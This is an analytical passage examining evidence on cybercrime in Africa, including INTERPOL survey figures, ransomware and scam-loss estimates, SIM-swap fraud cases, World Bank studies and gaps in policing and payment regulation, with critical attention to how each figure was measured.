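South Africa accounted for 92% of TrendAI's ransomware detections in Africa in 2025, and INTERPOL calls Southern Africa the continent's most heavily targeted region. But the 92% figure also depends on where TrendAI has customers.

Cabo Verde ranked second, with 16,997 ransomware detections to Nigeria's 5,822. Its rate per person was more than a thousand times Nigeria's and far above South Africa's. A few infected networks that repeatedly raised the same alert could have produced the whole total, so the figure is not good evidence that this small island state is the centre of African ransomware.

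Other data in the assessment yield quite different maps:

| Supplier | What it counted in 2025 | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | Ransomware detections | South Africa 92%, Cabo Verde 4% |
| Fortinet | Botnet detections | Angola 38%, Cameroon 24%, South Africa 9% |
| Shadowserver Foundation | Vulnerabilities in systems online | South Africa 44%, Kenya 12%, Nigeria 9% |
| TrendAI | BEC detections, by origin | South Africa 70%, Nigeria 29% |
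| TrendAI | Sextortion detections, by origin | South Africa 30%, Kenya 13%, Côte d'Ivoire 11% |

Shadowserver's data should depend least on who buys which security products, because Shadowserver scans systems from outside. But it counts weaknesses rather than attacks, and a country with more systems online will usually have more weaknesses.

Ransomware's share of cybercrime in Africa depends on what is counted. It makes up 0.3% of TrendAI's malware detections there and 28% of the threat events that Mastercard recorded. In INTERPOL's survey, ransomware, banking trojans and data-stealing programs together account for 7% of reported cases. These figures can all be correct, because a security product may block the same old virus thousands of times, while police record a ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital as one case.

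The figures on origin need care because they may show where hijacked computers are rather than where offenders live. TrendAI made 600,000 detections of sextortion, which means threatening to publish someone's intimate images. INTERPOL presents these detections in a chapter on AI-powered methods, but says most of the campaigns ran through Phorpiex, a botnet that sends threatening emails in bulk from hijacked computers. The owner of a computer in Nairobi that sends these emails may be another victim, and the offender may be on a different continent.

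The assessment is inconsistent on business email compromise. INTERPOL names West Africa as the most active region for detections in one chapter and traces 70% of them to South Africa in another. The offenders' nationality may partly explain the inconsistency. Microsoft lists four active groups, all Nigerian, of which one works from Nigeria and the others from South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, and Türkiye and Northern Cyprus. That three of the four operate abroad, in places that are not obvious examples of weak states, counts against the idea that fraudsters settle where policing is weakest, but four groups are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

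INTERPOL also interprets detection counts inconsistently. It takes the many ransomware detections in South Africa as a sign of heavy targeting, the few in Central Africa as a sign of under-reporting, and the few trojan detections in East Africa as a sign that offenders there prefer mobile money fraud. Any of these explanations may be right, but the counts can't show how much danger a region faces if a low count is taken to mean hidden danger rather than less danger.

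### Counting countries that report a problem

Many of the survey's other results have the same limitation as the 55%: they count countries in which officials see a problem, whatever its size. Scam centres are an example. INTERPOL uses the term for organised sites of online fraud, many of which hold people against their will and force them to take part. It reports such centres in 72% of countries. Broken down, the answers look less dramatic:

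| Perceived presence of scam centres | Share of countries | Countries (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely present | 8% | 3 |
| Very present | 17% | 6 |
| Moderately present | 33% | 12 |
| Slightly present | 14% | 5 |
| Not present at all | 17% | 6 |
| No information | 11% | 4 |

Fourteen of the 72 points come from countries that answered "slightly present", and only a quarter of all respondents chose "very" or "extremely". Scam centres certainly exist in Africa. In 2024 INTERPOL described a group in Cameroon that held people from seven countries captive until they recruited others. A year later, the Zambian authorities found a scam centre and confiscated 372 forged passports while breaking up a suspected trafficking network. The survey also shows that officials in most countries believe they have something similar, but it doesn't measure how many centres there are or how many people work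 in them.

Mobile money fraud is even more widespread, with officials in 35 of the 36 countries reporting it. The figure doesn't help compare those countries, because it counts a country with a handful of cases the same as Kenya.

National figures are more informative if it is clear what was counted. INTERPOL reports that SIM swap fraud in Kenya rose 327% in 2025, with more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards and about $3.8 million taken from mobile wallets. The headline of the news story it cites refers to a rise in Safaricom's investigations, which could reflect more fraud, more investigators or both. The losses average only about $31 per card. Many of the cards probably never led to a theft, and a few victims probably lost a great deal.

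In Tanzania, by contrast, fraud attempts fell by 19% after the authorities enforced SIM registration more strictly. Reporting improved at the same time, according to the headline of the story INTERPOL cites. Better reporting should raise the count, so the real fall may have been larger. This is weak evidence about one country, but unlike the continental figures, it links a change in an institution to a change in fraud.

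Under-reporting affects almost every recorded figure. Officials in 32 of the 36 countries (89%) called it a pervasive challenge. Their reasons included fear for an organisation's reputation, uncertainty about legal duties and the lack of a formal way to report. According to INTERPOL, Ghana requires organisations to disclose incidents within 24 hours, and only Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa require it within 72 hours. The 89% does not measure the share of crimes that go unreported, which could be half or nearly all.

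The effect on trends is easy to see in a simple formula:

recorded crime = actual crime × share reported

If a new hotline raises the share of crimes reported from 5% to 10%, recorded crime doubles with no change in actual crime. In February 2025, Burkina Faso opened a platform for reporting cybercrime, so an initial jump in its figures would be good news because it would mean more victims were reporting.

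Under-reporting is probably worst where victims have nobody competent to report to. If so, recorded crime understates harm most in the countries covered by the claim about weak institutions, and low figures there are no reason to reject it. Under-reporting could explain why evidence for the claim is missing, but it doesn't show that the claim is true.

Officials' perceptions also shift from one survey to the next. INTERPOL (2025) put cybercrime at more than 30% of reported crime in West and East Africa. A year later, it gave that figure for West and Southern Africa but not East Africa. Officials had chosen from bands ranging from "below 10%" to "more than 30%", and apparently fewer than half of the countries in any region chose the highest. With perhaps five replies from East Africa, one or two different answers could change the result for the whole region.

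### What survives

The most reliable figures, though INTERPOL mislabelled them, come from two operations in which police identified about 123,000 victims and nearly $678 million in losses. These totals can be read as a minimum for frauds with some connection to Africa, wherever the victims live. They show that the harm is large even if most of it is never reported to the police.

In the survey, officials in 20 countries reported noticing AI in cybercrime at least occasionally, including three countries where they noticed it frequently. Together with the cases that AI companies have documented, this makes it very likely that AI-enabled crime is now common enough for ordinary police forces to come across it. How much it adds to African losses is unknown. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) suggests looking beyond total costs to indicators such as AI-generated code in samples of malicious software,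 discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in whom fraud operations hire. These would track the use of AI more directly than total costs do.

The assessment does not give comparable fraud rates per person or account, so it cannot show whether exposure is higher where institutions are weaker. The most useful additions would be the numbers of attempted and successful thefts, and the amounts lost and returned, per 100,000 active mobile money accounts. The Bank of Ghana's yearly figures for fraud cases and money at risk are closer to this than any of the continental totals.

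## Are countries with weak institutions hit harder than others?

Most known ransomware attacks hit organisations in rich countries, so ransomware groups do not appear to attack countries with weak institutions more often. People in countries with weak institutions may still lose a larger share of their income to scams. Scam surveys suggest that Kenyans and Nigerians do, but the surveys' loss estimates vary widely from year to year, and officially reported losses give the opposite ranking.

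### Small losses and small incomes

Dividing losses by income turns the earlier formula for exposure into a test of version 2:

loss as a share of income = attempts per person × success rate × average loss × share not recovered ÷ income per person

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person per year | 10 | 4 |
| Success rate | 1% | 2% |
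| Average loss | $1,000 | $100 |
| Share not recovered | 60% | 95% |
| Income per person | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Final loss per person | $60 | $7.60 |
| Loss as a share of income | 0.12% | 0.38% |

Offenders make fewer than half as many attempts per person in the poor country as in the rich one, and they take $8 per person, compared with $100. But people in the poor country lose about three times as large a share of their income.

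If the poor country had the rich country's success rate and recovery, its residents would lose $2.40 each, or 0.12% of income, the same share as in the rich country. Better institutions could therefore close the whole gap. But if offenders then made ten attempts per person there too, the loss would rise to 0.30%, because $100 is a larger share of a $2,000 income than $1,000 is of a $50,000 income. Poor countries can lose more relative to income even with equally good institutions, so a fair test of the claim would compare countries with similar incomes and different institutions.

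Averages also don't show how badly a small theft, like the one from Diana, can hurt the victim. Anthony (2023), in *Cyber Resilience Must Focus On Marginalized Individuals, Not Just Institutions*, describes a Nigerian customer, Aaliyah, whose savings were emptied by a fraudulent deduction after she used a poorly protected card terminal. She bore the loss rather than her bank. In a Kenyan study that Anthony cites, fraud losses often exceeded a day's wages.

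### Where ransomware groups find their victims

Many ransomware groups name their victims on websites known as leak sites. Because the groups compile these lists themselves, the lists depend less than police statistics do on a country's ability to detect and report attacks. The lists are still incomplete, since victims who pay quickly may never appear, and they sometimes include false claims.

*Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, a report by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), puts 48% of ransomware attacks in Europe and Eurasia, 5% in Oceania and 4% in Africa. The regional shares add up to 100% without the United States, so ODNI apparently left US attacks out of the total. Africa has about 1.5 billion people and Oceania about 45 million, so Oceania has roughly 40 times as many attacks per person.

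Attacks per person may be the wrong measure, however, because ransomware groups look for organisations with computers and money. Africa produces roughly 4% of the world's economic output outside the United States, about the same as its share of attacks, so it is attacked about as often as the size of its economy would suggest. But economic output doesn't explain all the differences between regions. South America had 10% of the attacks and about 5% of the output, while East and South Asia had 14% of the attacks and about 40% of the output.

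Other sources add some detail on individual countries:

- The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, publishes a map of ransomware incidents. Cutler (2023), in *2022 RTF Global Ransomware Incident Map*, counts confirmed incidents in 105 countries in 2022, so more than half of the world's countries had at least one.
- In Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025*, South Korea enters the ten most attacked countries after one group, Qilin, targeted its financial sector. South Korea is rich and has capable institutions, and a single campaign was enough to change its rank.
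- BriefGlance's *Ransomware Attacks Target English-Speaking Nations, Threatening 30% of Global GDP* puts the US share of ransomware activity at 40% in late 2025. This is a short news summary and a weak source, but few would dispute that the United States is the main target.

Even large collections of incidents are far from complete. CyberPeace Institute's *Ransomware Follow the Threat Actor* (2025) draws on a record of 2,753 incidents from 2020 to 2025. Check Point Research counted an average of 535 new victims a month on leak sites. At that rate, ransomware groups would name about 2,753 victims in just over five months.

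A country can suffer great damage even if it is rarely attacked. In 2022 ransomware hit almost 30 government agencies in Costa Rica, and the government declared a national emergency. *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues, 2024) reports an estimated loss of about $30 million a day for 56 days, or 2.3% of GDP. The estimate may be too high, because some of the business that stopped probably resumed later, but even half that amount would be a very large loss from one attack. The loss may have been so large relative to GDP because Costa Rica is small, rather than because of the quality of its institutions.

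### What the scam surveys find

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit that brings together banks, technology companies and public bodies, runs the largest international survey of scam victims. Its *Global State of Scams* (2025) surveyed 46,000 adults online in 42 countries and territories. The regional results roughly match the factors in the formula. The third column of figures is the second divided by the first.

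| Region | Had a scam experience | Lost money | Lost money, among those with an experience | Victims who reported the scam and recovered at least part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 68% | 41% | 60% | 20% |
| South America | 72% | 41% | 57% | 21% |
| Middle East | 51% | 25% | 49% | 42% |
| Europe | 53% | 20% | 38% | 35% |
| North America | 66% | 24% | 36% | 34% |
| Asia | 53% | 19% | 36% | 27% |
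| Oceania | 73% | 22% | 30% | 44% |

Scam experiences were slightly more common in Oceania than in Africa, which does not support version 1. But people in Africa who experienced a scam were twice as likely to lose money, and less than half as likely to get any of it back. The claim about weak institutions predicts this pattern.

The sample explains only a little of Africa's higher rate of losses. People who join online survey panels in Africa are probably younger and better educated than the general population, and GASA found that both groups lose money more often. But the difference is only three or four percentage points worldwide, while Africa was 18 points above the world average. Inexperience with digital payments or a greater need for quick income could explain more, and neither is a failure of police or regulators.

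"Africa" here means Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, which are among the continent's larger and more digital economies. The survey had 1,000 respondents in each. It included none of the states with the weakest institutions, such as Somalia or the Central African Republic.

#### Losses of 11% of GDP?

GASA reports that scams cost Nigeria 11.3% of GDP and Kenya 10.9%, compared with 0.2% in the United States and 0.02% in Sweden. The United Nations Development Programme's *Countering Digital Scams* repeats this finding, saying that some developing countries lose "10 to 11 percent of GDP". *Africa Lost $57.8 Billion To Cybercrime* (2026) attributes to GASA a total that would be almost 2% of the continent's GDP.

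The Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimates a country's scam losses by multiplying the share of survey respondents who lost money by the number of adults and the average loss. In the United States, 558 of 2,500 respondents lost an average of $1,087, which comes to $64.8 billion when scaled up to 267 million adults. This method is reasonable where nearly everyone is online, but less so in Africa, where most people do not use mobile internet. Those people have fewer chances to encounter many of these scams and usually have less to lose.

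The average loss is a bigger problem. Kenya has about 30 million adults and an economy of about $120 billion. For scams to cost 10.9% of GDP, the 53% of adults who reportedly lost money would have to lose about $800 each, more than a third of Kenya's yearly output per person. South African victims lost only $130 on average, though South Africans earn much more. A TransUnion survey of 495 Kenyans, reported by Tech-ish, also found losses of KES 108,132, or about $840, so GASA's figure is probably not a simple calculation error. Both surveys may have reached unusually prosperous Kenyans, or some respondents may have counted profits that a scammer had promised them.

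Earlier results also make the 2025 percentages hard to believe. A year earlier, GASA put losses at 3.6% of GDP in Kenya and 3.4% in South Africa, according to European Business Magazine's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai Unveil 2024 Global State of Scams Report*. In 2025, Kenya's share tripled and South Africa dropped out of the top ten, where the lowest share was 0.7%. GASA changed its method between the two years and warned readers to treat comparisons with caution. These percentages depend too much on the method to be used to set policy.

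#### The 2026 method

GASA changed its method again in 2026. According to GASA's *Measuring What Matters*, respondents now choose a range for their loss before giving an exact amount, and must confirm larger losses. GASA removes losses greater than a household's annual income unless the respondent gives supporting details. That rule should matter most in poor countries, where a misplaced zero can easily push a reported loss above a year's income.

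News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026) reports that the estimate of New Zealand's scam losses fell from NZ$3 billion to NZ$503.5 million, although the share of adults who had encountered a scam barely changed. The new estimate is based on 90 answers, so a few large losses could change it a great deal.

GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026) found that 9% of adults worldwide lost money to scams, down from 23% in the previous edition. GASA's *State of Scams in Africa* (2026) found that 21% did in the same four countries as before, so respondents there are still more than twice as likely as the global average to lose money. Among people who interacted with a scammer, about 40% in the African countries lost money, compared with 26% worldwide. Scammers' higher success rate in Africa persisted under a much stricter method, which makes it the best evidence for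 version 2.

This pattern does not hold in every African country. The share of adults who lost money or data was 36% in GASA's *State of Scams in Kenya* (2026), 22% in its *State of Scams in Nigeria* (2026) and 19% in its *State of Scams in South Africa* (2026). If the regional average counts the same losses, Egypt's share must be only about 6% or 7%, below the world average. Kenya's high share may be due more to its heavy use of mobile money than to unusually poor policing. Anthony cites a separate survey in which nearly half of Kenyan mobile money users had lost money in 2021.

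A deliberately cautious calculation gives a more believable loss for Kenya. Suppose the 36% is right for half of Kenyan adults, the other half lost nothing, and each victim lost $130, South Africa's average in 2025. Kenyans would then have lost about $700 million, or 0.6% of GDP. For France, GASA's new method gives €4.65 billion, or about 0.16% of GDP. Version 2 would still be true of these two countries, but Kenya's loss as a share of GDP would be about four times France's, whereas the 2025 gap between Kenya and the United States was fifty to one.

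It is less clear whether institutions cause such gaps. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia had the fourth and fifth highest scam losses relative to GDP in the 2025 survey, at 2.1% and 1.7%, yet both ranked in the top ten of the International Telecommunication Union's 2020 cybersecurity index. The index mostly records laws, strategies and agencies, so a country can score well without protecting scam victims. Still, the two countries are some evidence against the idea that formal cybersecurity capacity keeps scam losses low.

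### Reported losses give the opposite ranking

Losses that victims or companies report to an official body are much lower than survey estimates. They also reverse the order of the countries:

| Country | Measure for 2025 | Amount | Approximate share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Losses reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | 0.07% |
| Australia | National scam losses | More than A$2 billion | 0.07% |
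| Nigeria | Fraud in digital payments | ₦25.85 billion | Under 0.01% |
| Ghana | Value at risk in fraud cases | GH¢101 million | Under 0.01% |

The US amount is derived from the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy*, and the Australian amount comes from the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. Nigeria's interbank payment system compiled the Nigerian figure, which EconoTimes reported in *Nigeria's Payment Fraud Losses Fell 51% As Africa's Cybercrime Losses Rose* (2026). The Ghanaian figure comes from the Bank of Ghana.

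The table's figures for the US and Nigeria are not directly comparable, although US losses appear at least seven times as large as a share of GDP. The measures cover different crimes. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, while the Nigerian figure covers only fraud in the payment system. Under-reporting also differs. The Consumer Federation of America estimates true US losses at $148.2 billion by multiplying reported losses by 7.1. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) puts them at $68 billion, more than four times the amount in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

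Nigeria's true losses would have to be more than 1,000 times its recorded losses to reach GASA's 11.3% of GDP, and about 30 times to match the 0.2% that GASA found in the United States. A factor of 30 is possible in a country where few victims report to anyone, but no study has shown it. Serianu estimates Kenya's cybercrime losses at $230 million for 2025, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025), or about 0.2% of GDP. That is close to the American survey estimates and less than a fiftieth of the loss implied by GASA's 2025 survey.

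Survey estimates of scam losses are uncertain even in rich countries with good data. Gallup's $68 billion is close to GASA's $64.8 billion, but this is weak confirmation because the surveys differ on how many people were victims. Gallup found that 6% of American adults had been scammed, while GASA found that 22% had lost money. The totals are close only because Gallup's average victim lost about four times as much.

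As in INTERPOL's tallies, one large case distorts the Nigerian trend. Recorded losses fell by 51% in 2025, but they rose by about a fifth if one ₦31.1 billion incident is excluded from the 2024 total.

### Does cybersecurity capacity reduce the damage?

The most ambitious statistical work on poorer countries comes from the World Bank. Vergara Cobos and colleagues used two databases of publicly known cyber incidents. One, from the University of Maryland, holds about 11,000 incidents from 2014 to 2022, mostly from English-language sources. The researchers built the other by using software to search almost five million news articles in 98 languages. It holds 27,787 incidents in 179 countries from 2017 to 2022.

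High-income countries had 76% of the incidents in the first database and 70% in the second, but only about a sixth of the world's people. They therefore had more than ten times as many recorded incidents per person as other countries. Part of this gap must come from better detection and disclosure in rich countries. Their share was lower in the database that covered more languages, as expected if English-language sources miss incidents elsewhere. The Maryland database has no incidents for two thirds of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

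#### Incidents and income

To study the economic damage, the researchers compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for changes that affected all countries in a given year. They also controlled for population, internet use and mobile subscriptions. In low- and middle-income countries, a 1% increase in incidents was associated with 0.0138% lower GDP per person, so a doubling of incidents would be associated with a fall of about 1%.

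The estimate for high-income countries was 0.0087%, which was not statistically significant. Although the estimate for poorer countries was significant, the two have similar margins of error, and the difference between them is well within what chance could produce. With the second, larger database, the estimate for poorer countries was 0.0092% and no longer significant. The study therefore gives weak evidence that incidents accompany lower income, and no real evidence that they do more damage in poorer countries.

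The result could be biased in either direction. A country that is growing richer may also detect more attacks, which would hide some of the harm. An economic crisis may also push more people into cybercrime, in which case lower income would be causing the extra incidents. The researchers describe these findings as correlations. A further calculation links each additional incident to a loss of $2.40 to $2.70 per person. That is hard to believe, because in a country of 50 million people it would mean a loss of at least $120 million for every hack that reaches the news.

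World Bank (2024) nevertheless says that a developing country could raise GDP per person by 1.5% within a decade by reducing cyber incidents. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, the book behind this claim, defines the reduction as a fall from about 50 major disclosed incidents to 7. The estimate holds only if the incidents cause the lower income. A government could also reach 7 by disclosing fewer incidents, without any benefit to the country.

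#### Capacity and growth

Vergara Cobos and colleagues tested the role of institutional capacity more directly. They asked whether industries that attract many cyberattacks grew faster in countries with stronger cybersecurity commitments, using data from 183 countries between 2014 and 2021. They measured commitment with the International Telecommunication Union's 2014 index, and an industry's attractiveness to attackers by the number of known incidents in the United States.

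After adjustment for differences between countries and between industries, the results matched the expected pattern. Manufacturing grew about 1.6 percentage points a year faster in countries above the median on the index than in those below it. Agriculture, which suffers few attacks, grew almost 2.8 points slower.

But a simpler explanation is that governments that write cybersecurity strategies and set up a CERT may also be better at building roads, supplying electricity and attracting factories. Manufacturing would then grow faster relative to farming even without cyberattacks. The researchers tried to address such problems with an instrument, a variable that should affect growth only through cybersecurity. But they built it partly from whether heavily attacked industries had grown more slowly in each country. An instrument made from the outcome it is supposed to explain cannot rule out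 other causes, so the researchers go too far when they say the results "prove" an effect.

The study also measures growth, not the number of victims or the money they lose. Its results are consistent with the claim that weak institutions increase exposure, but the study does not test that claim.

### Offenders follow the money

The main reason to doubt version 1 is that fraudsters and ransomware groups want money, and rich countries have more of it. In GASA's 2025 survey, the average Austrian victim lost $2,885, 22 times as much as the average South African victim. The Maryland database classifies 60% of incidents in high-income countries as financially motivated, but only 30% elsewhere, where protest, espionage and sabotage play a larger part. Combined with the number of incidents, these percentages imply that about 86% of financially motivated incidents occurred in rich countries. Within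 Africa, the concentration of ransomware detections in South Africa fits the same explanation, though detections may not be a reliable measure of attacks.

Cheaper attacks could weaken this preference. In the invented example above, an attempt brings in an average of $10 in the rich country and $2 in the poor one. If an attempt takes $5 worth of someone's time, only the rich country is worth attacking. Both countries are worth attacking if an attempt costs three cents, as an automated email did in the German phishing trial.

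Offenders will not necessarily target both richer and poorer victims. If they have only a few mule accounts, or a few people who can take a video call, they will earn more by keeping those for richer victims. Poorer victims become attractive when the fraud is almost fully automated, or when offenders have no good way to reach richer people. A likely example is a local offender with access to mobile money wallets. AI may therefore increase fraud by local offenders against poorer Africans before it attracts many foreign groups.

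Poverty protects institutions from cybercriminals less than it protects individuals. A pension fund holds the savings of many people, so it can be a valuable target even if most of its members earn little. After an attack on Kenya's National Social Security Fund in May 2025, a hacker calling himself Devman demanded $4.5 million, the fourth-largest ransom demand listed in Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* for the first half of that year.

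Ransomware groups also have a reason to look for new victims. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* estimates that only 25% to 27% of victims were paying, a record low. *The global cyber landscape in 2025*, by Estonia's cybersecurity authority (RIA), reports that profit per attack fell in 2025. Groups could respond by attacking many smaller and less protected organisations, including more in poor countries. They could equally concentrate on a few large companies that can't tolerate downtime.

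There is little sign so far that ransomware attacks are shifting towards Africa. ODNI found that Africa's share of attacks did not change between 2023 and 2024. In Latin America and the Caribbean, incidents in the Maryland database grew by 30% a year, compared with 20% worldwide. Cheap AI cannot explain that growth, because the data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

Payment companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many thefts are attempted on accounts of different sizes. If lower costs are drawing offenders towards poorer people, attempts on small accounts should rise faster than attempts on large ones, and the average theft should shrink. Ghana's shift towards more but smaller cases fits this prediction, though better reporting could also explain it. Attempts that a company's systems block automatically would be a better measure, because they do not depend on victims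 reporting them. For ransomware, researchers could track the revenue and home country of the victims each group names, and check whether groups known to use AI moved towards smaller organisations in poorer countries before other groups did.

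## How do gaps in policing and regulation make fraud pay?

Thieves can turn a stolen mobile money balance into cash within hours, while investigators may wait weeks for a court order to freeze an account or see a telecom company's records. This delay helps explain why victims in countries with weak institutions might recover less (version 3 of the claim). There is less support for the idea that such countries become bases for offenders (version 4). Fraudsters benefit from a low risk of punishment, but they also need skills, contacts and working payment systems, which the weakest states often lack.

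### The path of a stolen payment

Few fraud victims can get the kind of help Peter Mwanzo received when he was in charge of Kenya's Kasarani police division. Thieves swapped his SIM card and, in under six hours, moved KES 597,100 from his bank account to his M-PESA account, sent it to a number he did not know and withdrew it in Mulot, Bomet County. According to Business Today's *SIM Swap Fraud*, a criminal intelligence unit helped him trace the theft to the SIM swap and also questioned Safaricom staff.

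Arrests take much longer. In another Kenyan case, thieves withdrew KES 450,500 in October 2024, according to ThreatCluster's *Kenyan pharmacist loses Sh13.9 million in SIM swap fraud*, an automated news summary. Techpoint Africa's *Techpoint Digest 1405* reports that detectives arrested a suspect in June 2026 over a theft of more than KES 450,000, which appears to be the same case.

No single case documents every step, but together they show how far the authorities lag behind:

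| Step | Time taken | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thief empties a wallet | 37 minutes | Diana, Ghana |
| Thief moves money from bank to wallet to cash | Under 6 hours | Mwanzo, Kenya |
| Telecom company restores the stolen number | About a day | Kariuki, Kenya |
| Police get SIM-swap records through a court | Weeks | INTERPOL |
| Court orders a freeze on an account | Weeks to months | INTERPOL |
| Police arrest a suspect | About 20 months | Theft of October 2024, Kenya |
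| Court settles who must repay the victim | Over 4 years | Kariuki, Kenya |

INTERPOL reports that banks and payment companies can detect suspicious transfers but lack the legal authority or technical channels to freeze accounts or block SIM swaps without a court order. Telecom companies often refuse to release their SIM-swap logs without one. INTERPOL is generalising across countries with different laws, and a bank does not always need a court order to act. In Kariuki's case, the Kenyan High Court expected the bank to question the transfers before the money left. A court order matters more once the money has reached another company.

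By then it is usually too late to save the money. Suppose half the money remaining in the receiving wallet leaves every 30 minutes. A freeze after one hour would save 25% of the original amount, and a freeze after three hours would save less than 2%. Cutting a court procedure from three weeks to one would not save any of the stolen money, but it might save evidence, because an agent may remember for a few days who collected the cash, and a telecom company may keep its logs for months. Victims therefore need a way to stop a payment within minutes, and investigators need companies to preserve records until a court can decide on access.

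Separating these steps would also help limit police surveillance. Zambia passed a cybersecurity law in 2025, a few months before its police broke up the $300 million investment scheme. New Lines Magazine's *Inside Operation Serengeti 2.0 and Africa’s War on Cybercrime* reports that the law helped the police do so, but that critics object to its vague ban on "false information" and to real-time surveillance with few procedural checks. A law could let companies hold a suspicious payment for a day without letting the police read anyone's messages.

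#### Who gets money back

In the 2025 Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) survey, still the best comparative evidence on recovery, African victims who reported a scam were less likely to recover anything than those in any other region. Police operations also recover little. INTERPOL coordinated Operation Red Card 2.0 in 16 African countries in December 2025 and January 2026. The operation led to 651 arrests and recovered $4.3 million of $45 million in losses, or just under 10%.

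Kenyan mobile money users seem to recover lost money more often. Anthony cites a survey by Financial Sector Deepening Kenya, a development organisation, in which nearly half of users lost money in 2021 and a quarter could not recover it. That could mean a quarter of all users or a quarter of those who lost money, so either about half or three quarters of the people affected got their money back. The survey may include small payments that are easy to reverse, but it suggests that a payment company's own procedures can matter as much as the police.

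Companies have little reason to improve those procedures if customers bear the losses. Anthony notes that banks and telecom companies often have customers sign agreements that free the company of responsibility for breaches on the customer's side. Penalties for poor security can also be lower than the cost of better security. More detectives would not close this gap in regulation. The Kariuki ruling may do more, because it makes careless SIM swaps expensive for telecom companies that allow them.

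### What the police say they lack

In INTERPOL's survey, 94% of agencies reported insufficient digital forensics tools, which investigators use to recover data from phones and computers. Inadequate budgets were a problem for 78%, as were shortages of vehicles, specialists and devices for locating phones. Only six of the 36 countries (17%) had cybercrime units with more than 100 staff, and many units had fewer than ten.

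Staff numbers mean little unless they are compared with population. A unit of ten in Cabo Verde would have one officer for every 50,000 people, while a unit of 100 in Nigeria would have one for every two million or more.

INTERPOL also writes that 8% of intelligence analysts have advanced expertise in AI. Like the survey's 55% figure for AI involvement, this is probably a share of countries rather than of analysts. If so, officials in three countries rated their analysts' expertise as advanced, and the number of analysts who have it is unknown.

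The agencies had a reason to stress shortages, because they were rating their own needs for an organisation that also provides training. But in the same survey, 61% rated their legal frameworks as satisfactory to excellent, which makes their complaints about equipment somewhat more credible. INTERPOL's African cybercrime programme also did not hold its first workshop on mobile phone forensics until December 2025, in Harare, although phones are central to fraud on the continent.

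Outside companies can supply some of the missing skills. New Lines Magazine reports that TRM Labs, an American company that traces cryptocurrency, linked members of the ransomware gang Bl00dy to Ghana, where the authorities then arrested 68 people. The gang had used simple methods to launder its money, which made the link easier to find.

The survey can't show how far African police lag behind others, because it has no comparison group and asks about resources instead of results. Police in rich countries complain of shortages too. Better measures would be the median time from a report to the freezing of funds, the share of reports that lead to a suspect, and the share of suspects whom courts convict. INTERPOL recommends that national units start tracking cases resolved, assets recovered and evidence that courts accept.

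### Why the risk of punishment stays low

In the simplest economic account of crime, a fraud is worth committing if

gain > cost of the attempt + chance of punishment × cost of punishment

The chance of punishment depends on several steps:

chance of punishment = share of frauds reported × share of reports solved × share of solved cases that end in conviction

Suppose victims report 10% of frauds, police solve 5% of the reports and courts convict in half of those cases. Then one fraud in 400 leads to a conviction. At $200 per fraud, an offender would take an average of $80,000 for each conviction. Longer prison sentences would not change that figure. If twice as many victims reported and police still solved 5% of the reports, the average would fall to $40,000.

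Police often can't keep up with fraud reports, and AI could make this worse. If a unit can investigate 1,000 cases a year and receives 10,000 reports, it can look into one in ten. If automated messages double the number of reports, that falls to one in 20. Each offender's risk of being investigated is then about half what it was, even if they have never used AI. The same would happen in a rich country, but a ten-person unit has fewer colleagues to call on for help. This is probably the most direct way AI could do more damage where institutions are weak, though nobody seems to have measured it in Africa.

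Some offenders inside telecom companies lose their jobs but never face the police. Safaricom investigated 113 cases of staff misconduct in its 2025 financial year, dismissed 113 people and reported seven cases to law enforcement, according to People Daily's *Safaricom fires 113 staff amid strengthened governance and ethics measures*. Ngugi's *Safaricom fires 24 employees for M-Pesa fraud* (2022) reports that the company referred five of 27 cases to law enforcement in the year to March 2022. Many of these cases may have been breaches of company rules rather than crimes. But employees who sell SIM swaps have much less to fear if they expect only dismissal rather than a trial.

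Punishment also cannot deter people who don't know they are breaking the law. INTERPOL cites a 2025 survey in which almost 77% of Africans exposed to fraud had heard of money muling but only 12% understood its legal consequences.

### Do stricter SIM rules reduce fraud?

Stricter identity rules for SIM cards should make fraud riskier by linking thieves to a registered name, but only if vendors apply them. The Institute for Security Studies' *Weak enforcement measures exacerbate SIM swapping in the DRC* describes how fraudsters in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tell street vendors that their phone and identity papers were stolen. For 3,000 Congolese francs, a little over a dollar, the vendors move the victim's number to a new SIM card. The fraudsters then use the number to borrow money from the victim's contacts.

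Insiders can get around the rules at larger organisations too. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor families, lost $1.2 million in the country in 2022 when staff colluded in a SIM-swap fraud. ENACT (2025), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, reports that more than 1,700 families did not receive their payments of about $700 each.

The original sources offer only weak support for the three figures in INTERPOL's assessment, from Kenya, Tanzania and Nigeria, that seem to connect fraud with identity rules.

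#### Kenya's 327% rise

The 327% figure is a rise from 11 investigations to 47 at one company, Safaricom, as allAfrica reported in October 2025. Those investigated were almost certainly Safaricom's own staff. Safaricom's data also include 57 cases of unauthorised access. Together, the two categories account for 104 of the 113 cases that ended in dismissals.

Safaricom's *2023 Sustainable Business Report* lists 6, 4, 10 and 14 SIM-swap investigations in the financial years 2020 to 2023. The later jump to 47 could mean that more employees were helping thieves, or that the company was catching more of them. TechCabal's *Safaricom fires 113 employees over fraud as internal cases rise* notes that in 2024 the company introduced automated systems to flag risky swaps, which should have raised the number of cases it found.

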